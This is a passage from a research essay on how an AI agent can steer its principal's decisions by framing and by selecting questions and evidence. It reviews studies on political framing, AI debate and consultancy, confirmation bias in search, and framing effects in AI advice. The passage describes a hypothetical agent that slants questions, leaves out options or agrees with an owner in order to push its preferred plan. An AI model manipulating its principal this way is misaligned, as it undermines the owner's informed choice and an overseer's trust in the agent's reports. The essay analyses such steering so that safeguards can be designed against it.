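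An application can remove most of this freedom by fixing the number, length and timing of objections in advance and having a separate model write them. That model should write objections to every plan without being given the agent's preference. Its objections could still differ in strength, but the agent could no longer choose which plan they target. With only two plans, the owner would hear a case against each, much as in a debate.

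The principal could also choose what the critic attacks. Han and Martelaro let the designers mark which ideas the AI should challenge further and which it should leave alone. Of the 15 designers who worked with the AI, 11 used this to protect ideas they already had, including plans to use a chatbot or other AI. Letting people choose the target keeps the agent from choosing it, but also lets them protect the ideas that most need criticism. An application could let the principal add targets for the critic without letting anyone remove the agent's own recommendation from the list.

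## Advocates on both sides: competing political frames and AI debate

An application could go further than adding a critic and give each plan its own advocate. Political psychologists have found that opposing frames roughly cancel out when they are about equally strong. AI researchers have since had two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and in two experiments people became more accurate after hearing both sides. But those debates were about facts, and neither experiment measured a framing gap.

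### Political frames in competition

In politics, a frame usually emphasizes one consideration. One speaker discusses a rally as a matter of free speech and another as a risk of violence. Strictly, a framing effect is a change of opinion between two descriptions of the same outcome, such as "200 saved" and "400 die", so a change of opinion between the two rally frames doesn't qualify. An agent's question can also emphasize one consideration, for instance by mentioning only that plan A is certain or only that plan B might recover everything.

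Sniderman and Theriault objected in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004) that most framing experiments had shown people one side, while real politics usually offers two. In their survey experiment on government spending for the poor, some people heard about giving the poor a chance to get ahead, some heard about higher taxes, and some heard both. Another experiment, on whether to allow a hate group's rally, did the same with free speech and the risk of violence. A single frame moved people in its direction. People who heard both were more likely to take the position that fitted their existing political principles.

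Sniderman and Theriault therefore judged answers by whether they matched people's existing values. That standard suits the shop owner's question, which has no correct answer, but an experimenter must measure the owner's values separately to apply it. It also can't be applied when the owner's values don't rank the two plans.

Chong and Druckman examined unequal contests between frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Their two experiments concerned a proposal to limit urban growth and an extremist group's rally. They sorted arguments into strong and weak using ratings from people who were not in the experiments. On urban growth, preserving open space was a strong argument for the limits and economic cost was a strong argument against them. The weak arguments were that limits would build a sense of community and that voters lacked the competence to decide the issue.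 Participants read no argument, one argument, or some combination, and some read the same argument more than once.

| Arguments people read | Effect on their opinion |
|---|---|
| One strong argument | Moved towards that side |
| One weak argument | Little change |
| Strong arguments on both sides | Close to the opinion of people who read no argument |
| A strong argument against a weak one | Moved towards the strong side, even when the weak argument appeared more often |

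In some cases, a weak argument even backfired and pushed people further towards the strong one it opposed.

Giving each plan equal space would therefore not make an agent's question balanced. The agent could write three dull sentences for plan B and one good sentence for plan A, and plan A would probably still gain. If the weak case backfired, the owner would have been better off hearing nothing in favor of plan B. Strength in these experiments also meant only that raters found an argument persuasive, and a persuasive argument can still rest on a bad estimate or appeal to something the owner doesn't care about.

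Labels can influence people more than either side's arguments. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that when parties are polarized, people rely more on party endorsements and less on substantive arguments. In an agent's question, the word "recommended" is the closest equivalent to a party label. If the owner knows which plan the agent prefers, two well-matched advocates may have little influence, so an application should show their arguments before the recommendation if those arguments are meant to count.

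### A decision-maker who already leans one way

Lawyers have long argued that trials with two opposing sides keep a judge from deciding too early. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). Students judged whether a man accused of assault had acted lawfully. Some had first read about similar cases that led them to expect an unlawful act. All then received the same facts about his case, either from one presenter who covered both sides or from two who each represented one. The earlier cases influenced the students' judgments less when there were two opposing presenters.

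The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška later objected that the single presenter was a poor model of a European judge, who investigates the case instead of passively listening. That objection matters less here, because an AI agent that gathers the facts and writes the question is a single presenter.

Of the older experiments, this one comes closest to the problem of a slanted question, because the students leaned one way before they heard any arguments. But their expectation came from other cases, and knowing that similar defendants were usually guilty might be relevant. Describing an option in terms of gains gives the owner no such information. Hearing two advocates might also weaken the influence of that wording, but the experiment did not test this.

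### How AI debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models argue opposite answers to a question, and a person who could not have worked out the answer alone decides which model is right. The proposal depends on it being harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one. If so, the model with the true answer has an advantage, and rewarding models for winning debates encourages them to be honest.

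Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran debates in these steps:

1. The judge reads a claim, says whether it is true or false, and gives a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
2. One AI argues that the claim is true and another argues that it is false. Both can cite sources that the researchers supplied.
3. The judge replies, and can question either AI or ask it to clarify a point.
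4. The judge and the two AIs repeat this exchange until they have completed three rounds.
5. The judge gives a final answer, a new confidence rating and a written reason.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer over the same number of rounds. The judge can question the consultant, but no opponent replies. The answer is assigned at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time. This matches the balance of a debate, where exactly one side is right, but it also makes the consultant a much worse adviser than most people would tolerate.

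### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure.

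| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Skeptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both people with mainstream views and skeptics. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the skeptics somewhat more accurate. Among skeptics, the final 4.7-point difference between the two procedures could be due to chance. Each procedure had 448 sessions, but they came from the same 68 people, so they provide less information than sessions with 448 different judges would.

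The consultancy results also show that a lone adviser can change many people's minds even when it is wrong, though it is more persuasive when it is right. When the consultant argued against judges who had started with the correct answer, only 49.3% kept that answer. When it argued against judges who had started with the wrong answer, 74.7% changed their minds.

Across all consultancy sessions, judges were on the consultant's side 50% of the time at the start and 73% at the end, which gives a rough measure of steering. If a consultant were as successful with owners choosing between two repairs, 73% would choose plan A when the consultant argued for plan A, and 27% would choose it when the consultant argued for plan B. That 46-point difference is almost as large as the framing gap in the original disease problem. Debate prevents this kind of steering because both answers have an advocate in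 every session, whichever one the agent prefers.

Judges were also less likely to abandon a correct answer after debate. Among those with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between stated confidence and the actual outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and the score after consultancy was worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50% confidence.

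### Unfamiliar science

Judging one debate may affect how a person judges the next. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided this by giving each person a single topic. Their five experiments had 507 participants in total. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well.

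By design, about half of the participants in each group began with a false general belief. For example, someone who thought that supersonic airliners never existed would probably also accept the false statement that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, instead of the true one that it restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters did not know what the judge believed.

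After debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92; *p* = 0.028). In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce.

Those figures are less decisive than they look. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so accuracy would have risen by almost 9 of the 16 points even if the debate had only made people guess again at random. The final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or, with groups this small, than the 48.8% after consultancy. Better evidence comes from a second group, who saw the same kind of debate and then discussed it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, which random guessing could not explain. That gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the two groups together make a real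 benefit likely.

Judges who had been less confident beforehand gained about 4 points more than confident ones, again too small a difference to rule out chance. Confidence after the debate was more useful. Among people who had seen a debate on the statement they judged, 61.3% answered correctly, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher. Only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold, so an application that accepted only confident answers would need another way to settle most questions.

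Discussion did not improve accuracy, which moved from 63.0% to 62.2%. When Carro and colleagues instead combined the individual answers they had already collected into group votes, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This suggests letting members of a shop's board vote separately after hearing the debate, at least when the question has a correct answer.

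### An adviser that is usually right

A consultant that argues for a random answer is easy to beat, since anyone who always trusts it will be wrong half the time. Real advisers usually do better, and people know it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore tested judges who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that fits one's existing beliefs, so a judge who believes the model is competent may accept its answer too readily.

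The researchers gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. All participants first guessed the answer themselves. Half of them then read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Finally, all participants questioned the model in an open conversation.

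Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy. Final accuracy was 73% for people who read them, 69% for people who did not, and 75% for the model alone. But the arguments did make people defer less to the model. Judging by the average shifts, someone who began undecided would have ended up about 83% confident in the model's answer without the arguments and about 74% confident with them. In the minority of cases where the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (*p* < 0.001), though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

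Hearing both sides therefore protected against a wrong adviser. How much this helps depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If an agent's recommendations are nearly always good, an owner who starts to doubt them may reject more good plans than bad ones. If the agent has a stake in the answer, its overall record is a poor guide, because the agent may be reliable on routine questions but unreliable on those where its interests differ from the owner's.

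The arguments also made people's confidence match their accuracy less well, whereas Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved the match. The procedures differed in several ways. For example, neither argument in Recchia's experiment included a rebuttal of the other. In a second study, people checked a model's long answers by researching online, and half of the participants also had the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

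### When the judge is another AI

People can't judge a debate for every decision an agent makes, so some researchers have replaced the human judge with a weaker AI. The results vary with the judge. Carro and colleagues told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a true or a false general belief. After debate, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among the copies with the true belief but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false one, so each group moved further towards its starting view. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% in the first group and raising it from 11% to 21% in the second.

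Other models responded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% after debate, and from 3.5% to 20.2% among copies assigned false beliefs. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The belief instructions told judges to hold an assigned belief but revise it if the debate gave them good reason. Some of the results may therefore reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions more than how it weighed evidence.

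In a study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges with personas that imitated the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas and 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their uninstructed models probably already had many of the facts, so debate would have given them little new information.

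The critic's ability also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and a critic could agree or disagree with it, so neither had to argue against its own assessment. Debate improved a combined score for recognizing right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and had no detectable effect in the other two. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them.

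Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for an agent with an impatient principal. Each task in Rahman's experiment took about 11 minutes, so ten such decisions a day would take nearly two hours, whereas a short critique takes a minute or two to read. But Elasky and colleagues tested only AI judges, on tasks where a program could check the answer.

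### From facts to a choice between values

The owner's choice between plans A and B has no false answer to expose, so two equally persuasive advocates may cancel each other out and leave the slant of the question intact. Suppose an owner's leaning towards plan A is

*w* + *a* − *b*

where *w* is the push from the question's wording, *a* is the effect of the case for plan A, and *b* is the effect of the case for plan B. The gain wording makes *w* positive and the loss wording makes it negative. If the two cases are equally strong, *a* and *b* cancel and only *w* remains. The framing gap is the same as it would have been without a debate.

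A debate could still narrow the gap, because the advocates, like a lone critic, would probably mention whichever result the agent had left out. But a complete description states both results in one line, and it cut the gap by more than half in DeKay's experiment. A debate would have to narrow the gap further than that to justify the extra work.

Sniderman and Theriault's results suggest that if competing arguments remind owners of what they value, those values may affect their choice more and the wording less. An owner who cares most about keeping some customers would choose plan A under either wording, and one who can't bear a guaranteed loss would choose plan B. An owner without settled values may choose the plan with the better advocate. Chong and Druckman's results suggest this, since people favored the side with the stronger frame when the two frames were unequal.

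An experiment could separate these possibilities by measuring people's values, then asking them about the same two plans in either the gain or the loss wording, with or without a debate. The researchers would then compare the framing gap with and without debate. None of the AI experiments described here varied the wording in this way. If the ordinary gap were 24 points and debate halved it, detecting the change reliably would take about 500 people in each of the four groups, roughly four times as many as took part in all of Carro's experiments.

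Until someone runs it, the existing evidence supports a narrower use of debate. The owner's decision depends on facts such as whether plan B's chance of success is one in three and whether the old backup still works. Two advocates could argue about those, and the judge could check their claims against the disk's error log. The owner would then decide how much risk to accept, using a complete description with the corrected figures.

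### Who writes the question being debated

The researchers prepared the questions carefully. Rahman and colleagues removed claims whose style gave away the answer. Carro and colleagues wrote both statements in every pair themselves, though no outside expert verified them. Neither the debaters nor the judges helped choose the topics. But with an AI agent, the party seeking the decision may also write the question.

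Debate offers little protection against a question that is accurate but slanted. If the agent asks two advocates to debate whether plan A will lose 400 records, a perfect debate ends with the correct answer, yes. The answer is also yes if the agent instead asks whether plan A is certain to recover 200. Even if the debate is honest, the owner could come away with a different impression of the same plan depending on which question the agent asked.

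Leaving out an option creates a worse problem, because both advocates may have a reason not to mention it. If each advocate wins only when the owner picks its plan, neither gains by proposing to restore the old backup instead. One of them might mention the backup to support its own plan, for instance by arguing that plan B's gamble is safer if most records survive elsewhere, but neither has an incentive to say that the owner should reject both plans. A single critic who is free to challenge the whole question would be better placed to say so.

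The agent can also bias the debate by choosing a weak alternative. If it favors plan A, it can leave out plan B and set plan A against an obviously bad repair. Even if the advocates are equally capable, one of them will have almost no good arguments to make. If weak arguments backfire here, as they sometimes did in Chong and Druckman's experiments, the debate would make plan A look better than if the agent had offered it alone.

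An application could guard against some of this by letting the advocates challenge the question before they argue about the answer. Each could propose its own wording and name one option the agent left out. An advocate should earn credit for a useful addition even if its assigned plan then loses, because otherwise both would still be better off not mentioning the backup. The owner would see the agent's question beside the advocates' versions and could reject all of them.

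The owner should also be able to interrupt with questions. Judges in Rahman's debates could question either side, so a shop owner in their place could have asked about the backup. Carro's debate judges only read a finished transcript. Elasky and colleagues left out judges' questions because preliminary tests with AI judges had shown no significant effect on accuracy. That is reasonable for a programming problem whose full text the judge can see, but an owner may know something that the agent's question leaves out.

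## What people ask when they write their own questions

An advocate can challenge a slanted question only after the agent has written it. The shop's owner could instead write the question and have the agent answer it, so that the owner chooses the topic and wording. But people sometimes ask questions that favour what they already believe, and the answers tend to favour it too.

### What the agent gives up

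Suppose the agent reports only that the disk is failing and then waits. The owner can ask how many records are at risk, what a repair costs, or whether the old backup still works. The agent doesn't get to choose between "recovers" and "loses", put one plan first, or limit the choice to two plans. In Armstrong's example of cake and death, the AI got the answer it wanted by picking the seductive question, which an AI can't do if it writes no questions.

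The agent keeps some control. The owner won't ask about a disk that seems to be working, so the agent still decides when to raise the subject. It also chooses the evidence in its answer. But anyone who reads the exchange can now check that answer against the owner's question. If the owner asks how many records plan A loses and the agent replies with the number the plan recovers, a reader can see that the agent evaded the question.

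Having principals write their own questions would reduce slant only if they write more neutral questions than the agent would. "How many records can you save?" still frames the outcome as a gain when a principal writes it.

### Search terms that lean

The largest body of evidence on this comes from search engines. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as the health effects of caffeine and then wrote a Google search to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each search term on a seven-point scale, such as from health risks to health benefits. Any term rated away from the midpoint counted as narrow. Scientific American's *How You Search the Internet Can Reinforce Your Beliefs*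 gives two examples from the study, "caffeine negative effects" and "benefits of caffeine".

| Topic | Narrow search terms | Correlation between belief and direction of term |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impact of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 |
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 |
| Societal impact of bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 |
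| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 |

Psychologists call this confirmation bias in forming questions. It affects which evidence a person sees, unlike the better-known habit of dismissing unwelcome evidence after seeing it.

The bias is real but modest. Most search terms were neutral on every topic, and even at the highest correlation in the table, beliefs accounted for only about 6% of the variation in direction. The link was stronger (0.34) when 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. *The silent force behind online echo chambers?*, a publicity piece from Leung's university, Tulane, overstates the result by saying that 90% of people unknowingly phrase searches to match their beliefs. That figure may come from a different finding, that about nine in ten participants did not say they were looking for confirmation.

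These numbers are a reason to let the owner write the questions. The participants slanted between a tenth and a third of their questions, while an agent with a stake in the answer could slant all of them. The owner's slant also reflects the owner's beliefs rather than the agent's interests. However, this slant won't average out over a year of questions, as the effect of a random order does, because the same belief can tilt each question the same way.

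### From the search term to the drink

Leung and Urminsky next tested whether a narrow search changes what people believe. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", so earlier beliefs could not explain differences between the groups. On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term, by amounts ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy.

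To check whether the search term itself suggested an answer, the researchers gave another 251 people one of three caffeine terms but showed everyone the same results. Beliefs did not differ detectably between the groups. With about 84 people per term, the study could have missed a small effect, but the earlier differences seem to have come mostly from what people read. An owner's slanted question is therefore harmful mainly when the answer is slanted the same way.

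ChatGPT's answers had a similar effect. In a study of 774 people, participants read its answer to one of two opposite queries, and the two groups' views ended up about half a standard deviation apart on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. (The paper also reports a significant difference of 0.1 for caffeine, but a difference that small is unlikely to be significant with groups of about 100, so the number may be a misprint.) The answers acknowledged the other side, usually in a sentence at the end. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky argues that such a caveat is not enough, because readers respond to the relative weight of the evidence they see.

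The effect also appeared when people made a real choice. The researchers had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then pick an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks. The two groups had read different facts about caffeine, so framing alone may not explain the 16-point difference. The studies measured how a question affects which evidence people find, and none had people write their own question about a choice like the disease problem.

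Slanted searches also explain only a small part of why beliefs persist. In another study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after a search. Some searched with their own terms and the rest with "caffeine health benefits and risks". The coefficient linking earlier beliefs to later ones was 0.64 with people's own terms and 0.55 with the balanced term. Even with the balanced term, people who started out in favor of caffeine mostly stayed in favor of it.

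### Few people said they wanted agreement

In the four studies that report people's motives, between 5% and 11% said they chose their search term to confirm what they believed. Removing these people hardly changed the results. Motives matter because a narrow search gives people what they need if they want support for an argument, and Urminsky says that the lack of belief change would not be a problem in that case.

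Some people may not admit such a motive, or even notice it, but it was plain in one case from *When the source is a bot*. A participant who already believed that people should use only reusable utensils was comparing disposable bamboo utensils with recyclable plastic ones. The participant said, "I have to find some disadvantages," and typed "bamboo utensils disadvantages". The 16 participants in that study who showed confirmation bias with Google also showed it with Bing Chat.

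Most narrow searches have a more innocent explanation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a "positive test strategy", in which people look for things that should happen if their guess is right. For example, an owner who suspects a loose cable checks the cable. This strategy is close to the best way to gather information when the thing in question is rare. It fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, because every test then succeeds without showing that the guess is too narrow.

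### When each answer shapes the next question

Through conversation, an agent can influence questions it does not write. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 people research a controversial topic, such as student debt relief, using either web search or a GPT-4 chatbot. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of documents. The percentage of a person's queries that leaned towards their existing view exceeded the percentage that leaned against it by an average of 1.5 percentage points with web search and 15 to 16 with the chatbots. People wrote longer and more opinionated queries when they could write in sentences.

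The extra slant did not change people's stated attitudes or the essays they wrote afterwards, probably because the chatbot's answers were balanced. But those who had used a chatbot more strongly preferred an article that supported their view to one that opposed it.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues made some chatbots agree with the user's view and others disagree. The agreeable chatbot raised the slant in people's queries to 43 points, compared with 16 for a neutral one. The disagreeable chatbot lowered it only to 12, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent trying to promote plan A could therefore get an owner who already leaned that way to ask more questions in its favor, just by agreeing. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models' answers tend to follow the belief stated in a prompt, so models often agree even without such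 an aim.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically how agreement can create false confidence. Suppose a loose cable and a worn disk are equally likely to have caused the disk errors, and each error message points to the real cause 80% of the time. The owner guesses that the cable is loose. A helpful agent then picks ten messages in the proportions expected from a loose cable, with eight pointing to the cable and two to the disk. Each message multiplies or divides the odds by four, so an owner who mistakes the ten for a random sample will put the odds of a loose cable at 4⁸/4², or 4,096 to 1. An owner who guessed a worn disk would become just as sure of that. If owners are evenly split between the two guesses, half of them will become almost certain of the wrong cause.

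The general result concerns a person whose belief in each hypothesis *h*, after some initial evidence *d*₀, is *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The person states a guess drawn from those beliefs, and the AI supplies an example *d*₁ that it generates as if the guess were true. Averaged over the possible guesses and examples,

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

On average, then, people's beliefs move no closer to the truth, although each person becomes more certain. The people in this model reason perfectly and have no wish for agreement. Their only mistake is to assume that the AI chose its examples without regard to their guess.

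Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Over three rounds, people stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another sequence from an AI. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but someone who guessed "increases by 2" might get 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
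|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

More people dropped out of the random group, though too few to explain its lead. The task was also abstract and low-stakes. Still, sequences that ignored the guess worked better than sequences chosen to oppose it, and Sharma and colleagues found little benefit in a chatbot that opposed the user. When a question favors one answer, an agent would probably do better to choose evidence without regard to that answer than to argue against it.

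### Asking about things nobody has mentioned

Another weakness of unaided questions is that people can ask only about what they have in mind. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), 362 residents of New York and New Jersey searched a catalog of about 4,000 real events for one they would like to attend. Some used a menu of dates and categories with a keyword box, some described what they wanted to a chatbot, and some had both. One participant in 20 won a ticket or money.

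| | Menu | Chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalog | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with the chosen event (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

One chatbot user asked for "food related events", but the menu would have shown that there were none. Among people who had no particular event in mind, chatbot users valued the event they chose about $16 less than menu users did and $21 less than people with both tools. People looking for a specific event did just as well with the chatbot. Newer AI models made no detectable difference, which makes sense because the models only worded the replies and didn't affect which events the search found.

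A shop owner with a failing disk is more like the person with no event in mind. An owner who remembers the backup will ask about it, which is better than answering the agent's two-option question, but one who has never heard of the gamble in plan B won't ask about plan B. Writing questions also takes effort. Chatbot users spent 37% of their session composing queries and waiting for replies, compared with 3% for menu users, and they more often settled for one of the first ten events they saw.

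Having both tools worked about as well as having the menu alone, which suggests giving the owner a list of what is available and also letting them ask freely. If the agent writes that list, it again controls which options appear and in what order. The menu in Allu and Kagan's experiment came from a fixed catalog. The shop's application could likewise list every backup and repair tool on the system, without asking the agent to select them. Helping the owner write questions, for example with a prepared list of them, is a separate remedy.

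### Three ways to correct a narrow search

Leung and Urminsky tried remedies at three points: after the search, before it, and in the results.

In a study of 130 people, half did a second search on caffeine after seeing the results of their first. Their final beliefs matched their initial ones more closely (a correlation of 0.73) than those of people who searched once (0.58), though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from searching again. People apparently did not notice the slant in their first search and correct for it.

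**Considering the opposite.** Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked them how their beliefs might have differed with the opposite term. The two groups' average ratings of their beliefs were 1.67 points apart when this question came after the ratings, and 0.87 points apart when it came before the search. The researchers call this insufficient, but a single question cut the difference by about half, roughly what complete descriptions did for the framing gap in DeKay's experiment. It may work less well outside the laboratory, because the participants knew which term they had been given and what its opposite was, while people who write their own slanted query may not notice that it has an opposite.

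**Broadening the results.** In the remaining studies, people wrote their own queries and a custom search engine or chatbot changed what came back without telling them:

- For 770 people who searched for how age affects thinking ability, the search engine returned either results for their own terms or a mixture of positive and negative results. Average beliefs were 3.28 with their own results and 3.88 with the mixture, where higher numbers mean a more positive view of aging.
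- For 193 people who searched for the effects of caffeine, half saw a list that alternated between results for their own term and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Average beliefs were 4.22 without the balanced results and 4.72 with them.
- For 793 people who asked a chatbot about age and mental ability, one version gave the most relevant answer and another covered pros, cons and several perspectives. The limit was about 250 words in both cases. Average beliefs were 3.40 after the narrow answer and 3.98 after the broad one.

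In all three studies, people rated the broader material about as useful and relevant as the narrower material. The chatbot study was large enough that anything more than a small drop would probably have shown up.

Leung and Urminsky's conclusion that changing the system works better than prompting the user is plausible, but they did not test the two on the same measure. They judged the prompt by whether it reduced the difference between two opposite searches, and the broader results only by whether they changed average beliefs, which is not necessarily an improvement. Neither topic had a correct answer to compare against, so the studies can't show that people became more accurate. Broad results would also do very well on the prompt's test, but for a trivial reason. If everyone sees the same mixture whatever they type, opposite queries can't lead to different evidence.

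### Who decides what counts as broad

This creates a dilemma for principal-set questions. The owner took over the questions so that the agent could not slant them, but an agent that broadens its answers has to decide what else the owner should see. If the owner asked how many records plan A would lose, an agent that favored plan A could answer truthfully, then add three paragraphs on how rarely such repairs go wrong and call them a broader perspective. The equal ratings for usefulness and relevance are less reassuring because they suggest that people would not notice the additions.

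Broader answers can also be worse. Urminsky gives the example of a search for where Barack Obama was born, where a broader answer might include conspiracy theories. He says broadening helps only to the extent that the added information is as good as the rest. Leung and Urminsky also note that broadening may only confuse someone who asks a simple factual question, such as the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower. Likewise, an owner who asks an AI what time the backup ran needs only the time.

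One reply is to let the principal choose between narrow and broad answers. When Leung and Urminsky described a "Search Broadly" button to 101 people, 84% said they were interested in using it. This is weak evidence that people would press it, and Urminsky says they might not do so very often. He thinks the button would still remind them that no single set of results is the true one. He and Leung do not claim to know the right balance between narrow and broad, and recommend making it easy to switch. Leung told Scientific American that it "is hard to predict" whether companies will offer such buttons.

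A button helps only people who suspect that their question is narrow, so the owners who most need it may be the least likely to press it. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, a review of earlier research, notes that people who are certain of their own expertise can be more prone to confirmation bias.

Disclosure does not depend on the owner noticing anything. An early AI version of Microsoft's Bing sometimes rewrote a slanted query and showed the user the new version, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". According to Urminsky, the narrow search effect disappeared on topics where Bing did this. But Bing did not do it consistently, and the effect remained when Leung and Urminsky tested Bing with searches about caffeine.

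The shop's application could combine disclosure with choice by splitting each answer into two labeled parts. If the owner asks "Will plan A save my customer records?", the first part answers that question. The second part shows and answers a broader question, "What can be done about the disk, and what would each option recover, lose and cost?" The owner can skip the second part or turn it off. The application's developer can write the broader question in advance so that the agent does not influence its scope.

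For simple outcomes, a fixed rule can replace the agent's judgment. Whichever half of the result the owner asks about, the agent also states the other half, so it answers "How many records will plan A save?" with "It recovers 200 and loses 400." The agent still needs judgment to decide which further risks or options to mention. An overseer can test that judgment by asking "Why is plan A better than plan B?" and "Why is plan B better than plan A?" in separate conversations. The direct answers should differ, but the parts that go beyond the question should contain the same facts.

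## How an AI's advice shifts with the wording of the person's question

An AI's advice can change with the wording of its owner's question, even if the AI has no aim of its own. Suppose the owner asks, "Plan B has a two-in-three chance of losing everything. Should I try it?" The AI might say no, but it might be less definite if the owner instead mentioned the one-in-three chance of recovering everything. The wording would then affect the decision twice, by shaping how the owner sees the risk and by shaping advice that seems to confirm that view.

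### One probability, two recommendations

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often wording changes an AI's advice on high-stakes decisions. The researchers built 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal disputes, and set the chance of a good outcome in each at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in turn. In one scenario, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance that the investment will turn out well, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. Seven models answered every version in separate conversations and had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

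The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 matched sets (32.4%). It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of sets. In most of the other changes, the loss wording made the advice more cautious. The recommendation went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording in 1,301 sets, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal |
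|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

Without GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the average rate would fall to about 27%. The study did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot show whether the problem has shrunk since.

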